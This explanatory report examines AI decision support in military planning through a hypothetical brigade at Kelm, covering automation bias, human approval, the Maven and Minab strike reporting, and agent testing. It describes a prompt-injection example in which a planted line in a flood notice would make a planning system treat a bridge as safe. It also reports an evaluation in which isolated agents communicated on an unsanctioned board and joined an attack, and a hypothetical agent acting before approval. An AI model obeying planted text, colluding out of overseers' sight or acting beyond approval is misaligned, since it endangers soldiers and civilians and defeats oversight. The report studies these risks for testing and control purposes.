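The next step is to find out how often the software is right on problems like this one. Suppose it has assessed 100 bridges and was right about 89 of the 90 dry ones and six of the ten flooded ones. The screen might truthfully display "95% accurate", but the figure that matters at Kelm is the software's 60 percent accuracy on flooded bridges.

The difference could change the decision. Let *s* be the chance that the software is right and *h* the chance that the engineer is right. If they disagree on a yes-or-no question, and their errors are independent, the chance that the software is right is:

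s(1 − h) ÷ [s(1 − h) + h(1 − s)]

| Accuracy of the software | Accuracy of the engineer | Chance that the software is right when they disagree |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 70% | 0.285 ÷ 0.320 = 89% |
| 60% | 70% | 0.180 ÷ 0.460 = 39% |

Based on the overall figure, the software is probably right, but the figure for flooded bridges makes the engineer more likely to be right. Neither figure shows that the bridge is safe to use. Even a 39 percent chance of failure is a good reason to inspect it before sending a truck, and ten flooded bridges are too few to give a precise error rate.

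The evidence for displaying error rates is indirect. Cadets paid more attention to advisers described as well tested, and officers in Lushenko's survey said they trusted more precise systems, but neither experiment compared people who saw a measured error rate with people who did not. The Australian trainees heard only that labels could be wrong, and because all of them heard this, nobody can tell whether the warning caused them to ignore the labels.

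A low error rate may also make people careless. Kahn and colleagues cite a review that found people made more automation-bias errors with consistently accurate systems than with systems whose accuracy varied. They also cite research in which the most effective designs encouraged people to check the output independently. In that research, explanations that were too simple or too demanding could increase misplaced trust. For the Kelm staff, a note saying "Right on six of ten flooded bridges; last inspection 11 years ago; check the middle pier" would be more useful than a percentage or ten pages of reasoning.

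### Assign someone to argue against it

Automation may make people talk to each other less. In an article for the Modern War Institute, Army psychologist Michael Hay describes NASA experiments in which flight crews used electronic checklists with automated cues. When the cues were wrong, these crews followed them more often than crews with paper checklists did, and discussed the decision less. An officer whose job is to object could restore some of that discussion.

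None of the military experiments described here tested this. The closest evidence comes from the short course that taught US officers to question their own assessments, which brought some of their judgements nearer to those of experts. The course did not involve AI, and it taught officers how to object rather than just telling them to.

The role could also produce the opposite error. If one officer always argues against the software, the staff may reject good advice because the objections are eloquent, or they may learn to ignore the officer. It would be better for the officer to argue against whatever the staff is about to do. For example, the officer could ask how old the inspection is when the staff is about to accept the warning about the bridge, or ask what information anyone has that the software lacks when they are about to dismiss it.

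### Practise with flawed output

Wilcox and Metcalf also want planners to "break" AI models in training before using them in operations, so that the planners see the models' limits for themselves. An instructor could give a staff 20 AI outputs, five of them with planted errors such as a truck that appears in two places or an order that leaves out the bridge inspection. A staff that rejected all 20 would catch every error but also reject 15 good outputs, so the instructor should score both the errors caught and the good outputs accepted. Some errors should be omissions, because a staff that practises only on false statements may never learn to look for what is missing.

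Nobody has shown that practice with AI errors works for military planning. The practice rounds at West Point taught participants to recognise aircraft, not to judge advice. CSET also warns that a system's design can contribute to automation bias even among highly trained users such as pilots. Practice with errors may also make people too suspicious of the software. Horowitz and Kahn cite research in which people trusted a system less after seeing it fail, even when it was usually reliable. The instructor should therefore tell the staff that the exercise contains more errors than the software normally makes, and give them the software's normal error rate.

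Hay writes that nobody knows how automation bias will appear in Army units under the stress of combat. He proposes experiments at the Army's combat training centres that vary fatigue, time pressure and the way AI presents its output, for example as a ranked list or with a confidence score. The same experiments could test these four procedures. Organisers would randomly assign the procedures to staffs, plant right and wrong advice in the planning software, and record how often each staff followed it.

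## Keeping the decision in human hands

Armies that use AI for planning promise that a commander will still make the decision. At Kelm, the software has ranked the plans by two o'clock on Tuesday morning, and the chief of staff could turn the top one into an order with a few keystrokes. Some of the reasons for waking the commander first are stronger than others.

### Reasons for a human decision

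The most familiar reason for keeping the decision with a person is legal responsibility. If a convoy drives into a minefield the staff knew about, an inquiry can question the commander and a court can punish negligence, but neither can do this to software. This shows only that a person must answer for the order, not that the person must work out the plan. *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading* (Kahn, 2025) gives an example from US aircraft carriers. F/A-18 pilots remain responsible for the aircraft during a catapult launch, but they keep their hands off the control stick because the flight computer sets the angle more reliably and manual corrections make a crash more likely.

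Moral responsibility requires more than signing the order. Suppose the Kelm software used a wrong weight limit for the bridge and never displayed it. If drivers drowned, the commander who signed the order could be blamed without having had a chance to notice the mistake. That would be unfair and would do little to prevent the next accident. Responsibility is therefore a good reason for human control only if the commander can see and change what the order depends on.

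The argument from political context is partly about knowledge and partly about authority. AI might have more information about the politics of the hill villages than anyone in the brigade, and might correctly predict that the elders would accept an escort in return for food after the flood. But it is for the division and the government behind it to decide whether the brigade may promise them food. Brittain-Hale and Soldaat (2026), in *AI, Automation Bias, And The Defence Of Clausewitzian Command Judgement*, warn that a system's design can hide political choices. If the designers make the system consider only the brigade's own losses, they have in effect decided that damage to the villages doesn't matter.

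Some officers also argue that AI cannot reason beyond its training data, so people must handle unfamiliar situations. That premise no longer holds as a general claim. In November 2026, a research system running an Anthropic model proved the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture, a long-standing problem in quantum computing. Scott Aaronson, one of the two computer scientists it is named after, reports in *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved!* that experts have gone through the proof and understood it. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (2026), an analysis by djbinder on the LessWrong forum, counts 32 of the 100 most-discussed open problems in mathematics as resolved within six months, during a wave of AI results. The models could not have copied these answers from their training data, because nobody had found them before.

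However, an AI's success in mathematics does not show that it has sound judgement in war. A model can make thousands of attempts at a proof without hurting anyone, a computer can check the result, and no enemy reacts. The Kelm commander gets one attempt, and may learn where the fighters are only after the trucks have left. AI did less well on a test of planning itself, MA-Bench, where the models met only a third of the requirements that called for an inferred judgement. But people struggle with unfamiliar problems too, as the operators in the Air Force's DASH-3 experiment did. An unfamiliar situation is therefore a good reason to gather more evidence, whether a person or an AI writes the plan.

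Enemies can deceive both people and machines, though often in different ways. Brittain-Hale and Soldaat argue that if many headquarters rely on similar models, they lose the variety of views that helps somebody notice a trick. Language models can also mistake text they retrieve for an instruction. *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (Richard, Frase and colleagues, 2026) describes this risk for military systems. At Kelm, the fighters could add a line to a public flood notice telling planning systems to treat the bridge as inspected and safe. An officer would find the line strange, but a model might obey it. The same officer might fall for a row of dummy vehicles that image-recognition software would reject.

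The last reason is that the people who carry out an order may trust it more if a human made the decision. A truck driver may be more willing to cross a mined hill road for a commander who can explain why and who will answer for the result. This is plausible, but there is little evidence for it. Officers in Lushenko's war college survey trusted AI more when people shared control of it, but the survey did not test whether soldiers follow orders. Drivers already carry out plans by staff officers they have never met, and may care more about whether a plan is good than about who made it.

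Responsibility and political authority would still be reasons for humans to decide even if AI planned better than any staff. The arguments about unfamiliar situations and deception depend on how well each system performs, so better systems could weaken them.

### What the rules cover

The main US rule is Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*. The version issued in January 2023 requires weapons to allow commanders and operators to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It does not require a person to approve every shot, and what counts as appropriate depends on the weapon and the circumstances. Most weapons that can select and attack targets without further human action need approval from senior officials before development and again before fielding. The directive does not cover software that compares two roads, because that software is not a weapon.

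The *Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy*, which the United States launched in 2023, is broader and applies to military AI in general, including decision support. More than 50 countries have endorsed it. Endorsing states agree to test systems throughout their service, train users to understand the systems' limits and have senior officials oversee uses with serious consequences. Kahn notes that it also mentions automation bias. But the declaration is not legally binding, and it does not say how a staff should review an AI-written plan.

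The main negotiations at the United Nations concern autonomous weapons. Governments agreed on 21 November 2026 to start developing rules and gave experts two years to write them, according to The Science Diplomat's *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty* (2026). They have not decided whether the rules will be legally binding.

The law of armed conflict applies to planners. Article 57 of the 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions requires "those who plan or decide upon an attack" to do everything feasible to verify that a target is not civilian. The United States has not ratified the protocol, but its law-of-war manual also requires feasible precautions. These duties are the same whether a target comes from an officer or from software.

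| Use of AI at Kelm | Rules that apply most directly |
|---|---|
| A drone finds and attacks fighters without further human action | Directive 3000.09, the law of armed conflict and any future UN rules |
| Software recommends targets for the mortars near the bridge | The law of armed conflict and the declaration's general principles |
| Software ranks the river road above the hill road | The declaration's general principles and the army's own procedures |

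The rules are least specific about which road to take, although a bad choice could kill more people than a badly aimed mortar. The headquarters therefore has to work out for itself what proper approval involves for most planning decisions.

### What makes approval more than a signature

According to Richard and colleagues, a supervisor needs an accurate picture of what the system is doing, as well as the awareness, authority and time to intervene. For a commander approving a plan, this means that six conditions must be met.

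Time is the easiest of these to measure. If the commander has 15 minutes to review ten options, each gets 90 seconds. That is long enough to read half a page, but not to open the engineers' report and ask about it. Giving half the options to another officer would allow three minutes for each, but then nobody would compare all ten.

The staff could instead spend 30 seconds checking each of the ten options for an obvious fault, such as too few trucks. This takes five of the commander's 15 minutes, so if two options pass, the commander has five minutes for each. Another solution is to decide how long each review should take before asking for any plans. If a proper review takes five minutes and the commander has 15, the software should produce only three options.

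Time to review a plan is of little use if the reviewer cannot see the evidence behind it. If an approval screen shows "Bridge: safe", the reviewer should be able to open the inspection record and see that it is 11 years old. The reviewer must also be competent to judge the evidence. The commander probably cannot tell whether a cracked pier matters, so an engineer should check the bridge assessment and sign it in their own name. The commander's approval then covers the choice between risks.

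The commander must also have a real alternative. If the order is due at four and only one plan is finished at a quarter to, the commander has no time to reject it and have another prepared. The Kelm staff should keep a second plan ready, even if it is simpler and less polished.

Formal power to refuse may not be enough either. A duty officer who has to justify every refusal to a general but can approve with one click will usually approve. Asking for a short reason in both cases makes the effort more equal. It also creates a record of reasons, the last requirement for proper approval. For Kelm, the record might read: "Chose the hill road because no engineer has inspected the bridge. Will reconsider if the engineers clear it before 7 p.m. on Wednesday." The record should also list the sources the commander saw, because an inquiry that has only the final plan cannot tell whether the commander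 overlooked a warning or never received it.

### Maven in the Iran war

The war against Iran, which the United States and Israel began on 28 February 2026, has been the main test of AI decision support in combat. CSIS reports that the Maven Smart System helped US forces strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, ten times what was possible before Maven. In May, Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, said US forces had used Maven in striking 13,000 targets in 38 days (Breaking Defense, 2026), an average of about 340 a day. That average fits a CSIS estimate that the campaign settled at 300 to 500 targets a day after three weeks (quoted in Al-Monitor, 2026).

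The New York Times (2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude, working with Maven and other software, helped identify points of interest but did not directly create targets. In a March statement quoted by CSET, Admiral Brad Cooper, who leads US Central Command, said that AI could reduce work that used to take hours or days to seconds, and that humans would always make the final decisions about what to shoot. DefenseScoop points out that Cooper did not name the systems his command used.

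A thousand targets in 24 hours is an average of one every 86 seconds. Reviewers could have spent longer than that on each target, since many people were working at once and may have prepared part of the list before the war. The published numbers do not show how long reviewers spent on a target, how many targets they rejected or how many they got wrong. Al-Monitor reports that the Pentagon and Palantir declined to comment on Maven's performance.

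The numbers are also counts of strikes, not plans. They show that a large headquarters can use such software under pressure for weeks and prepare targets faster with it, but not whether its commanders chose a better campaign as a result.

Speed does not necessarily make strikes safer for civilians either. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), an investigation for the monitoring group Airwars, found no evidence that early use of Maven in Somalia had reduced civilian harm. Harm increased when the US military introduced the software, although the timing alone does not show that the software was the cause.

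### The Minab school strike

On the first morning of the war, missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in the Iranian city of Minab, next to a naval base of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps (IRGC). A UN fact-finding mission concluded that two US cruise missiles had hit the school and killed 157 people, including 123 children. It found reasonable grounds to believe that the strike was a war crime, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). Some other death tolls are higher. In March, The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported at least 175 deaths.

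The evidence of US responsibility is strong, although the government has not formally accepted responsibility. *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike* (Stewart and Ali, 2026) reports that an initial military investigation found US forces were likely responsible. Cooper later testified that the incident "correlated" with a US attack.

Several accounts also agree that the information about the site was out of date. *US strike likely hit a school in Iran due to outdated intelligence*, by Cohen, Bordeaux and Mezzofiore, cites two people briefed on the preliminary findings. The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026) summarises later CNN reporting, in which three sources said that the Pentagon's target-development platform had repeatedly displayed warnings to recheck old intelligence and that officials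 ignored them for "expediency".

The most detailed account of AI's role comes from a Bloomberg investigation, which EconoTimes summarises. People involved in the military's internal review told Bloomberg that official records still listed the school as an IRGC facility. Maven then included the school among its recommended targets for the first day, and some Central Command staff trusted the recommendations too much. Specialists in civilian harm did not assess the site, an omission Bloomberg linked to staff cuts and decisions about their team's role.

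If this account is right, Maven passed on an old error to people who did not check it. Bloomberg did not report that the software ordered or carried out the strike. In March, officials familiar with the investigation had said human error was a more likely cause than new technology, according to Samaa TV. In Bloomberg's later account, the human error was relying too much on the technology, so the two causes are hard to separate.

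Nobody outside the investigation can yet say whether a staff without Maven would have avoided striking the school. The wrong label was already in the records, so a list prepared by hand might have included the site too. Slower work might have given somebody time to notice the playground, or it might only have delayed the strike. It is also unclear how much time the reviewers had, which evidence they looked at and whether Claude contributed anything to this target.

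David Petraeus, a retired US general, said in October that he believed a person had made the final call. Even if he is right, a person can make the final call without looking at the evidence. Judging by the published accounts, the approval of this target met some of the six conditions badly, because people disregarded warnings and the specialists best able to spot a school were missing. It is unclear from the accounts whether anyone felt able to refuse.

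The official findings could answer some of these questions, but the Pentagon has been slow to complete and release them. CNN's Zachary Cohen reported in July that leaders had delayed ordering a standard intelligence review of the strike for months. The Associated Press (2026) found no final accounting after more than 120 days. In October, Common Dreams' *Pentagon Plans to Withhold Report on US Massacre of Iranian Kids* (2026) and EconoTimes reported plans to hold back the findings until after the November elections. The public account of AI's role still depends mostly on unnamed sources.

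Central Command, the Pentagon's Maven office and Palantir have already made dozens of changes to the Maven software, according to The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL* (2026), which also summarises Bloomberg's reporting. Maven can now reassess the intelligence behind a target, flag inconsistencies and help analysts work out whether a building is civilian. It still cannot correct the military's official databases. If an analyst notices a school but nobody updates the record, the building may appear on the next list as a military site, just as an uncorrected count of trucks would return at Kelm's next update.

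### Whether approval becomes a formality

Critics argue that human approval can become a formality. Witnesses told Congress in September 2026 that human approval may not be enough to ensure control, because AI leaves less time to intervene (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*). Tech Brew's *The automated war machine goes into hyperdrive* describes the same worry about the Iran war, that oversight is becoming a rubber stamp.

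Richard and colleagues point out that approvals increase when a system becomes more reliable, but also when people get used to approving, so a high approval rate could reflect either. Suppose officers at Kelm approve 198 of 200 recommendations. They may have caught every error if only two recommendations were wrong, but if 20 were wrong, they approved at least 18 bad ones. The headquarters needs to know how many recommendations were wrong to interpret the approval rate, so it should record refusals and check a sample of approvals later.

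Loss of skill is a problem that develops more slowly. Brittain-Hale and Soldaat draw on the Prussian military theorist Carl von Clausewitz, who used the term *coup d'œil* for a commander's ability to grasp a confused situation quickly. They argue that this ability develops through repeated independent judgement, so officers who mostly accept recommendations will not acquire it. Commanders can then lose the ability to overrule the software, even though they still have the authority to do so.

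This argument is mostly theoretical, but research on automation gives it some support. Richard and colleagues cite work showing that more automation usually improves routine performance and often reduces workload, but makes people less aware of the situation and worse at taking over when the machine fails.

Brittain-Hale and Soldaat also cite research in which people accepted 60 to 80 percent of automated recommendations even when they were demonstrably wrong. Wrong advice misled the West Point cadets only about one time in 12, so no single rate applies to all officers and tasks.

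Kahn answers such worries by arguing that handing work to machines is nothing new and is often the purpose of a tool. Early pilots had to work constantly to keep an aircraft stable, while modern pilots supervise systems that do this for them. AI could similarly free officers to spend more time on strategic choices and on complying with the law. Kahn accepts that putting a person in front of a machine creates a false sense of security. Kahn therefore wants militaries to use their unusual control over training, testing and procedures to shape how people work with AI.

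The comparison with flying supports delegating some tasks more than others. A catapult launch follows the same physics every time, and the Navy can test the computer over thousands of launches. There is no comparable record for testing a computer's choice of road through hostile hills. Commanders lose little that matters if they never calculate driving times, but they would get out of practice at the main part of their job if they never weighed uncertain reports.

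The staff can also approve some outputs quickly. Nobody needs to deliberate over how the software sorted two hundred reports into folders. The staff can save full reviews for a list of outputs that it always checks, provided the list is short and somebody updates it when the situation changes.

Officers can also practise without the software. Brittain-Hale and Soldaat propose that commanders write accounts of their reasoning for others to examine, that headquarters assign people to challenge decisions, and that staffs keep a way of working without digital systems. A brigade could plan one exercise in four on paper and compare the time taken and the errors made from year to year. A steady rise in either would suggest that skills were fading. Trying these proposals would leave less time to train with the software.

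The objection is a strong argument against counting an officer's signature as a safeguard, but a weaker one for removing the officer, since an officer who rejects only one in ten bad plans is still useful.

### Agents that act across several systems

When staff use AI agents, the commander can end up approving a plan that is already under way. Suppose the Kelm staff asks an agent to prepare the hill road plan. The agent changes the truck count in the logistics system, asks the division for four more trucks and sends the engineers a warning to move. By the time the commander sees the plan, other units have begun to act on it. Rejecting it would mean recalling the engineers and explaining the request to the division.

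Approval therefore has to come before any action that is hard to undo, and different actions need different permissions:

| What the agent does | Who approves it |
|---|---|
| Reads reports and searches databases | Nobody, but the agent logs every source |
| Drafts a plan | An officer, before anyone uses it |
| Changes the brigade's records | The chief of the section that owns them |
| Sends a request or order to another unit | The chief of staff or the commander |

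The agent must also propose no more than people have time to check. If it proposes 40 changes an hour and each takes two minutes to check, one officer needs 80 minutes to check each hour's proposals. The officer will soon start approving changes without checking them, unless the staff slows the agent down or limits what it may propose.

The Pentagon has promised rigorous testing and oversight for Agent Network. Richard and colleagues examined whether existing tests can support such a promise. They collected 240 testing practices from 26 documents, mainly from the United States, Britain and NATO, and interviewed about a dozen experts. They found eight assumptions behind these practices and argue that AI agents weaken all of them.

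One assumption in testing is that a system will behave in much the same way when a trial is repeated. An agent may not, because its early choices affect its later ones and small differences can grow. Two staffs could give the same agent the same mission and receive different plans, even if neither made a mistake.

Another is that a tested system stays the same until someone changes it, but an agent with a memory changes as it works. Suppose that on Monday it infers from Saturday's sighting that the fighters are still at the bridge. If it stores this without marking it as an inference, the officer who takes over at midnight may read it as a fresh observation. The software version has not changed, so nothing prompts a new test.

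Parts that work separately may also fail when combined. One agent might plan for the convoy to leave at midnight while another schedules its escort for three in the morning, and each plan would pass its own tests. Agents can affect one another in less expected ways too. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (2026), by the evaluator METR, describes a cybersecurity test in July 2026 in which about 1,200 supposedly isolated OpenAI agents communicated on an unsanctioned message board, and about 700 joined an attack on an outside company. A headquarters that uses one agent to check another should not assume the two are independent.

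Richard and colleagues conclude that tests cannot support a broad claim that an agent is safe for command work, but could support narrower ones as methods improve. For the Kelm agent, the testing might work like this:

1. The brigade states exactly what the agent is for, such as planning supply convoys of up to 20 trucks from four named databases. A good result here says nothing about planning an attack.
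2. Testers grade the steps as well as the final plan. An agent might recommend the hill road, correctly, after reading the wrong bridge's weight limit, and the same mistake could be fatal next time.
3. A separate program blocks forbidden actions. If the agent tries to send an order without approval, the program stops the message, whatever reasons the agent gives.
4. Testers plant false reports and hidden instructions in the material the agent reads.
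5. Testers run the same mission many times, first with the agent's memory cleared and then with a week of accumulated work in it.
6. The whole staff uses the agent under realistic time pressure, with several agents connected if that is how the brigade will use them.

Testers can easily miss a dangerous error if they run an agent only a few times. If the agent makes such an error in 5 percent of runs, the chance that ten independent runs include no such error is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60 percent. Testers would need 59 runs for a 95 percent chance of seeing the error at least once.

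Grading so many runs by hand takes a long time. Language models can help, but they can be fooled. Richard and colleagues cite an experiment in which changing an agent's written reasoning, but not its actions, raised the false-positive rates of AI judges by up to 90 percent. They consider AI judges better suited to finding cases for people to examine than to certifying a system.

Testing has to continue after the brigade starts using the agent. Approval to use it could expire after three months, or earlier if someone connects a new database, changes the model or notices that its recommendations have shifted. A named officer should have the authority to switch it off, and the staff should practise working without it.

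These conclusions come from comparing the properties of agents with published testing methods, not from trials of military agents, and classified programmes may already do better. Richard and colleagues also leave open how to test whether a person can really supervise an agent. That would require experiments with people, and measurements of the agent's performance to judge how far they should trust it.

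## Testing whether people and AI together do better

To find out whether a staff plans better with an AI system, researchers have to compare people working alone, AI working alone, and the two working together. Many civilian studies have made this comparison, but very few military studies have.

### Better than people, or better than both

The claim that people and AI do better together can mean that a staff plans better with AI than without it, which researchers call augmentation. It can also mean human-AI synergy, which requires the staff with AI to plan better than AI alone as well.

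A team can easily achieve augmentation without synergy. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) describes an experiment on spotting fake hotel reviews. People working alone were right 55 percent of the time, the AI alone 73 percent, and people who saw the AI's answers 69 percent. Seeing the AI's answers made people 14 points more accurate, but they were still four points less accurate than the AI alone.

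Augmentation is the more useful measure where law or policy requires a person to decide, because AI alone is then not an option. Keeping a person in control may mean accepting worse results than AI alone would produce, and a headquarters should still know how much worse they are.

### What civilian experiments have found

Vaccaro and colleagues pooled 370 comparisons from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. On average, people working with AI did better than people alone, but worse than the better of people alone or AI alone (g = −0.23, 95 percent confidence interval −0.39 to −0.07).

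This kind of effect size measures the gap between two averages in standard deviations, a standard measure of how widely scores spread. If the better partner averages 70 points on a test and the standard deviation is 10 points, an effect of −0.23 means that the team averages 67.7. Given the interval, the average loss is probably between 0.7 and 3.9 points, which is small but unlikely to be due to chance. The teams scored 0.64 standard deviations higher than people alone, or 6.4 points on the same test.

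The results differed a great deal between kinds of experiment:

| Experiments | Team compared with the better partner | On the 10-point scale |
|---|---|---|
| All | −0.23 | 2.3 points worse |
| Choosing from a fixed set of options | −0.27 | 2.7 points worse |
| Creating something, such as a text or image | +0.19 | 1.9 points better, but possibly by chance |
| AI was better than people | −0.54 | 5.4 points worse |
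| People were better than AI | +0.46 | 4.6 points better |

Teams of people and AI showed a clear gain only where people alone had outperformed the AI. In a test of identifying birds, people alone were right 81 percent of the time, AI alone 73 percent, and the two together 90 percent. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also better at telling when the AI is wrong.

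In more than 95 percent of the systems, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output, which is how most headquarters intend to use AI. Only three experiments gave people and AI separate parts of the task in advance. Those teams gained 0.22 on average, but the gain could be due to chance because there were so few experiments.

Most of the AI in that review was older software that classified or predicted things. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) repeated the review for generative AI, using AI agents to find and read the studies. By October 2026 the agents had extracted 1,955 comparisons from 420 papers. People with AI again beat people alone, by 0.53. Only 171 comparisons also included AI alone, and in those, people with AI still did worse than whichever of the two did better alone, by 0.35 (interval −0.52 to −0.18).

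Teams did better in the newer studies when people and AI divided the work, although those studies may have differed in other ways. The researchers checked only 30 papers themselves at each stage, so some of the extracted numbers may be wrong. In both reviews, results varied so much that the average is a poor forecast for any one headquarters.

### When overruling the AI helps

A good adviser and a sensible commander together can still do worse than the adviser alone. For example, suppose the Kelm commander and an AI system each answer 100 yes-or-no questions, such as whether a road will be open by morning. The AI is right 90 percent of the time and the commander 70 percent, and their errors are independent.

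| | AI right | AI wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Commander right** | 63 | 7 |
| **Commander wrong** | 27 | 3 |

The commander and the AI disagree on 34 questions, and the AI is right on 27 of those, or 79 percent. If the team always follows the commander, it gets 63 + 7 = 70 right, the same as the commander would alone. If it always follows the AI, it gets 90 right. Someone who always knew which of them to believe would get 97 right.

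Starting from the AI's 90, every correct override adds one right answer and every mistaken override removes one:

team's score = 90 + correct overrides − mistaken overrides

A commander and an AI together do better than the AI alone only if the commander's overrides are right more often than wrong. Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi (2026) prove in *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?* that this holds whenever the AI is the stronger partner and the team accepts any answer that both agree on.

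This is harder than it sounds, because the commander has 27 chances to overrule the AI mistakenly and only seven to correct it. To improve on the AI's score, the commander must be almost four times as likely to reject a wrong answer as a right one. Rejecting five of the seven wrong answers and three of the 27 right ones gives a score of 92, but rejecting five wrong answers and eight right ones gives 87. If the AI improved to 99 percent accuracy, the commander would have to be more than 42 times as likely to reject a wrong answer as a right one.

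People in experiments are much less selective than that. Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AI advice*, analysed more than 41,000 judgements from ten datasets, on subjects from skin cancer to faked videos. When people disagreed with correct AI advice, they adopted it only 34 percent of the time. When they disagreed with wrong advice, they kept their own correct answer 80 percent of the time. At those rates, the Kelm commander would adopt about nine of the 27 correct answers and keep about six of the seven, for a score of 63 + 9 + 6 = 78. That is eight points more than the commander would score alone, but 12 fewer than the AI would.

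Campagner and colleagues looked for the same pattern in seven studies of doctors who gave a diagnosis, saw an AI's opinion and then decided. The teams achieved synergy in three. In one of the other four, a study of knee scans, the radiologists were right 76 percent of the time, the AI 80 percent and the two together 77 percent. The radiologists rejected the AI's answer and kept their own 440 times, and were right in 202 of those cases (46 percent). In all four studies without synergy, the AI did better than the doctors did alone, and doctors who overrode it were wrong more often than right. In the three with synergy, the doctors' first diagnoses were slightly better than the AI's.

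Campagner and colleagues call this a "dominance trap", in which a strong AI discourages people from correcting it. They cannot tell from their data whether discouragement is the cause, because a stronger AI also leaves fewer errors to correct. The largest gain, from 79 to 88 percent on spinal X-rays, comes from seven orthopaedists and 12 images.

### Errors that differ

The Kelm calculation assumed independent errors. If the commander and the AI both relied on the same outdated map, they might both be wrong on eight questions instead of three. They would still score 70 and 90 separately, but the commander would be right on only two of the AI's ten errors. Even someone who always knew whom to believe would then score only 92.

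Doctors and AI seem to make different errors, according to the Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses*. Researchers compared more than 40,000 diagnoses made by medical professionals and five AI models on more than 2,100 written cases with known diagnoses. Groups that mixed people and AI were more accurate than groups of either kind alone. When the AI got a case wrong, a person often got it right, and vice versa.

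However, the researchers formed these groups on a computer by combining answers that people and models had given separately, so no doctor had to decide whether to believe a model. The result shows that the group had the knowledge it needed, but a real group might have discussed the case and agreed on the wrong answer. The cases were also written descriptions, not patients.

Berger, Analytis and colleagues propose a similar procedure for keeping judgements separate. A person and an AI each answer without seeing the other's response. If they agree, the answer stands, and if not, a second person who has not seen the AI's answer breaks the tie. The researchers simulated this with their ten datasets. In every one, it beat the usual arrangement, in which AI advises one person, and the average gain was about 4.5 percentage points.

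At Kelm, a second officer who is also right 70 percent of the time would settle about 24 of the 34 disagreements correctly, for a score of 87, which is much better than 78 but still below the AI's 90. To beat the AI, the second officer would have to be right in more than 79 percent of the disagreements.

The procedure also lets more of the AI's mistakes through. When the AI was wrong, the second person rejected its answer in only 47 percent of disagreements, compared with 80 percent for people who received the advice directly. The method still performed better overall because the AI was usually right. Accepting more of the AI's mistakes in exchange for better overall results is reasonable when sorting reports, but not when deciding whether a bridge will hold. The procedure also requires a second qualified person in a fifth to a half of all cases, and a small staff may not have one.

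### Feedback and conversation

The losses in the 2024 review may partly reflect how researchers ran the experiments. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (Berger, Burton and colleagues, 2026) re-examined the review's 74 papers. In a typical study, people did about 30 trials in a single session, with no practice, and never found out whether they had been right, so they had little chance to learn when to trust the AI.

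Only ten of the 74 studies told at least some participants the correct answers. The teams in those conditions did slightly better than the better partner, by 0.12, while teams without feedback did slightly worse, by 0.17. Neither figure is clearly different from zero. The contrast was sharper when the AI also explained its advice:

| | Team compared with the better partner |
|---|---|
| AI explains its advice, people learn the outcome | +0.30 (24 comparisons) |
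| AI explains its advice, people do not learn the outcome | −0.31 (148 comparisons) |

An explanation may persuade people whether or not the advice is right, and they can learn to tell right advice from wrong only if they find out the outcome. But the gain of 0.30 comes from few comparisons, and its interval includes zero. No study randomly assigned who received feedback, so something else about the studies that gave it could explain the difference.

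Conversation with a model may help too. *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy* (Riedl and Weidmann, 2026) used data from 667 people who answered multiple-choice questions in mathematics, physics and moral reasoning, first alone and then in conversation with a language model. Alone, people answered 55.5 percent of the questions correctly, OpenAI's GPT-4o 71 percent, and a small Llama model 39 percent. Talking to GPT-4o raised people's accuracy by an estimated 24 percentage points, and talking to Llama by an estimated 16, so people working with either model were more accurate than the person or the model alone. People improved even on questions the model could not answer alone.

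In a second dataset, people received an AI's advice and explanation but could not reply. On every question that the AI got wrong, they did worse than people without AI. Conversation could explain the difference from the first dataset, since someone who questions a model can expose a weak step in its argument or notice one in their own. But the datasets also used different tasks and different AI, so comparing them does not isolate the effect of conversation.

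Riedl and Weidmann also found that answering the questions well alone and working well with AI were overlapping but distinct skills. Some people who did well alone gained less from the AI than others did. People whose messages showed a better grasp of what information the model had tended to get more from it. The best planner in a headquarters may therefore not be the person who would use the planning software best.

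### From civilian tasks to planning

In nearly all these experiments, researchers could check answers against a known correct one, such as whether a hotel review was fake or a scan showed a torn ligament. Nobody can check a plan for Kelm this way. If the convoy takes the hill road and arrives late, the river road might have been better, or the same plan might have worked on a day with less rain.

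This also makes feedback scarce. A commander who overrules the software and chooses the hills may never learn whether the bridge would have held. If feedback is what makes AI explanations useful, adding an explanation to every recommendation could do harm in a headquarters where nobody checks the outcomes. However, staffs can get feedback on parts of a plan, such as driving times.

It is also unclear whether people or AI are better at planning, and the civilian results depend heavily on which is stronger. MA-Bench did not compare AI with a human staff, and DASH-3, where the best software beat people, tested only a narrow task. The answer probably varies by task, even within one headquarters. As models improve, the AI will be stronger at more tasks, and on those tasks a staff adds accuracy only if its overrides are good.

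Planning also involves both choosing and creating. Drafting courses of action resembles the creative tasks on which teams did better, while picking a road resembles the choices on which they did worse. This is a weak reason to try having people and AI draft together before they decide together, because the gain on creative tasks could have been due to chance.

Most experiments paired one person with one AI, whereas a staff is a group whose members already talk to each other. *Human-Machine Planning* (Chapa and Cantu, 2025) describes four planning exercises at the Marine Corps staff college in which some students had a language model. The students often asked one another questions instead of the model. They were keener to use the model outside their own field, as when the college assigned an artillery officer to plan supplies. That officer had the most to gain from the model's knowledge, but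 was less able than a supply officer to notice its mistakes.

The sizes of the effects found in civilian studies therefore do not carry over to planning, but a headquarters still should not assume that adding a person to good software, or good software to a staff, produces something better than either alone. The arithmetic of overrides applies to any yes-or-no judgement, including those inside a plan.

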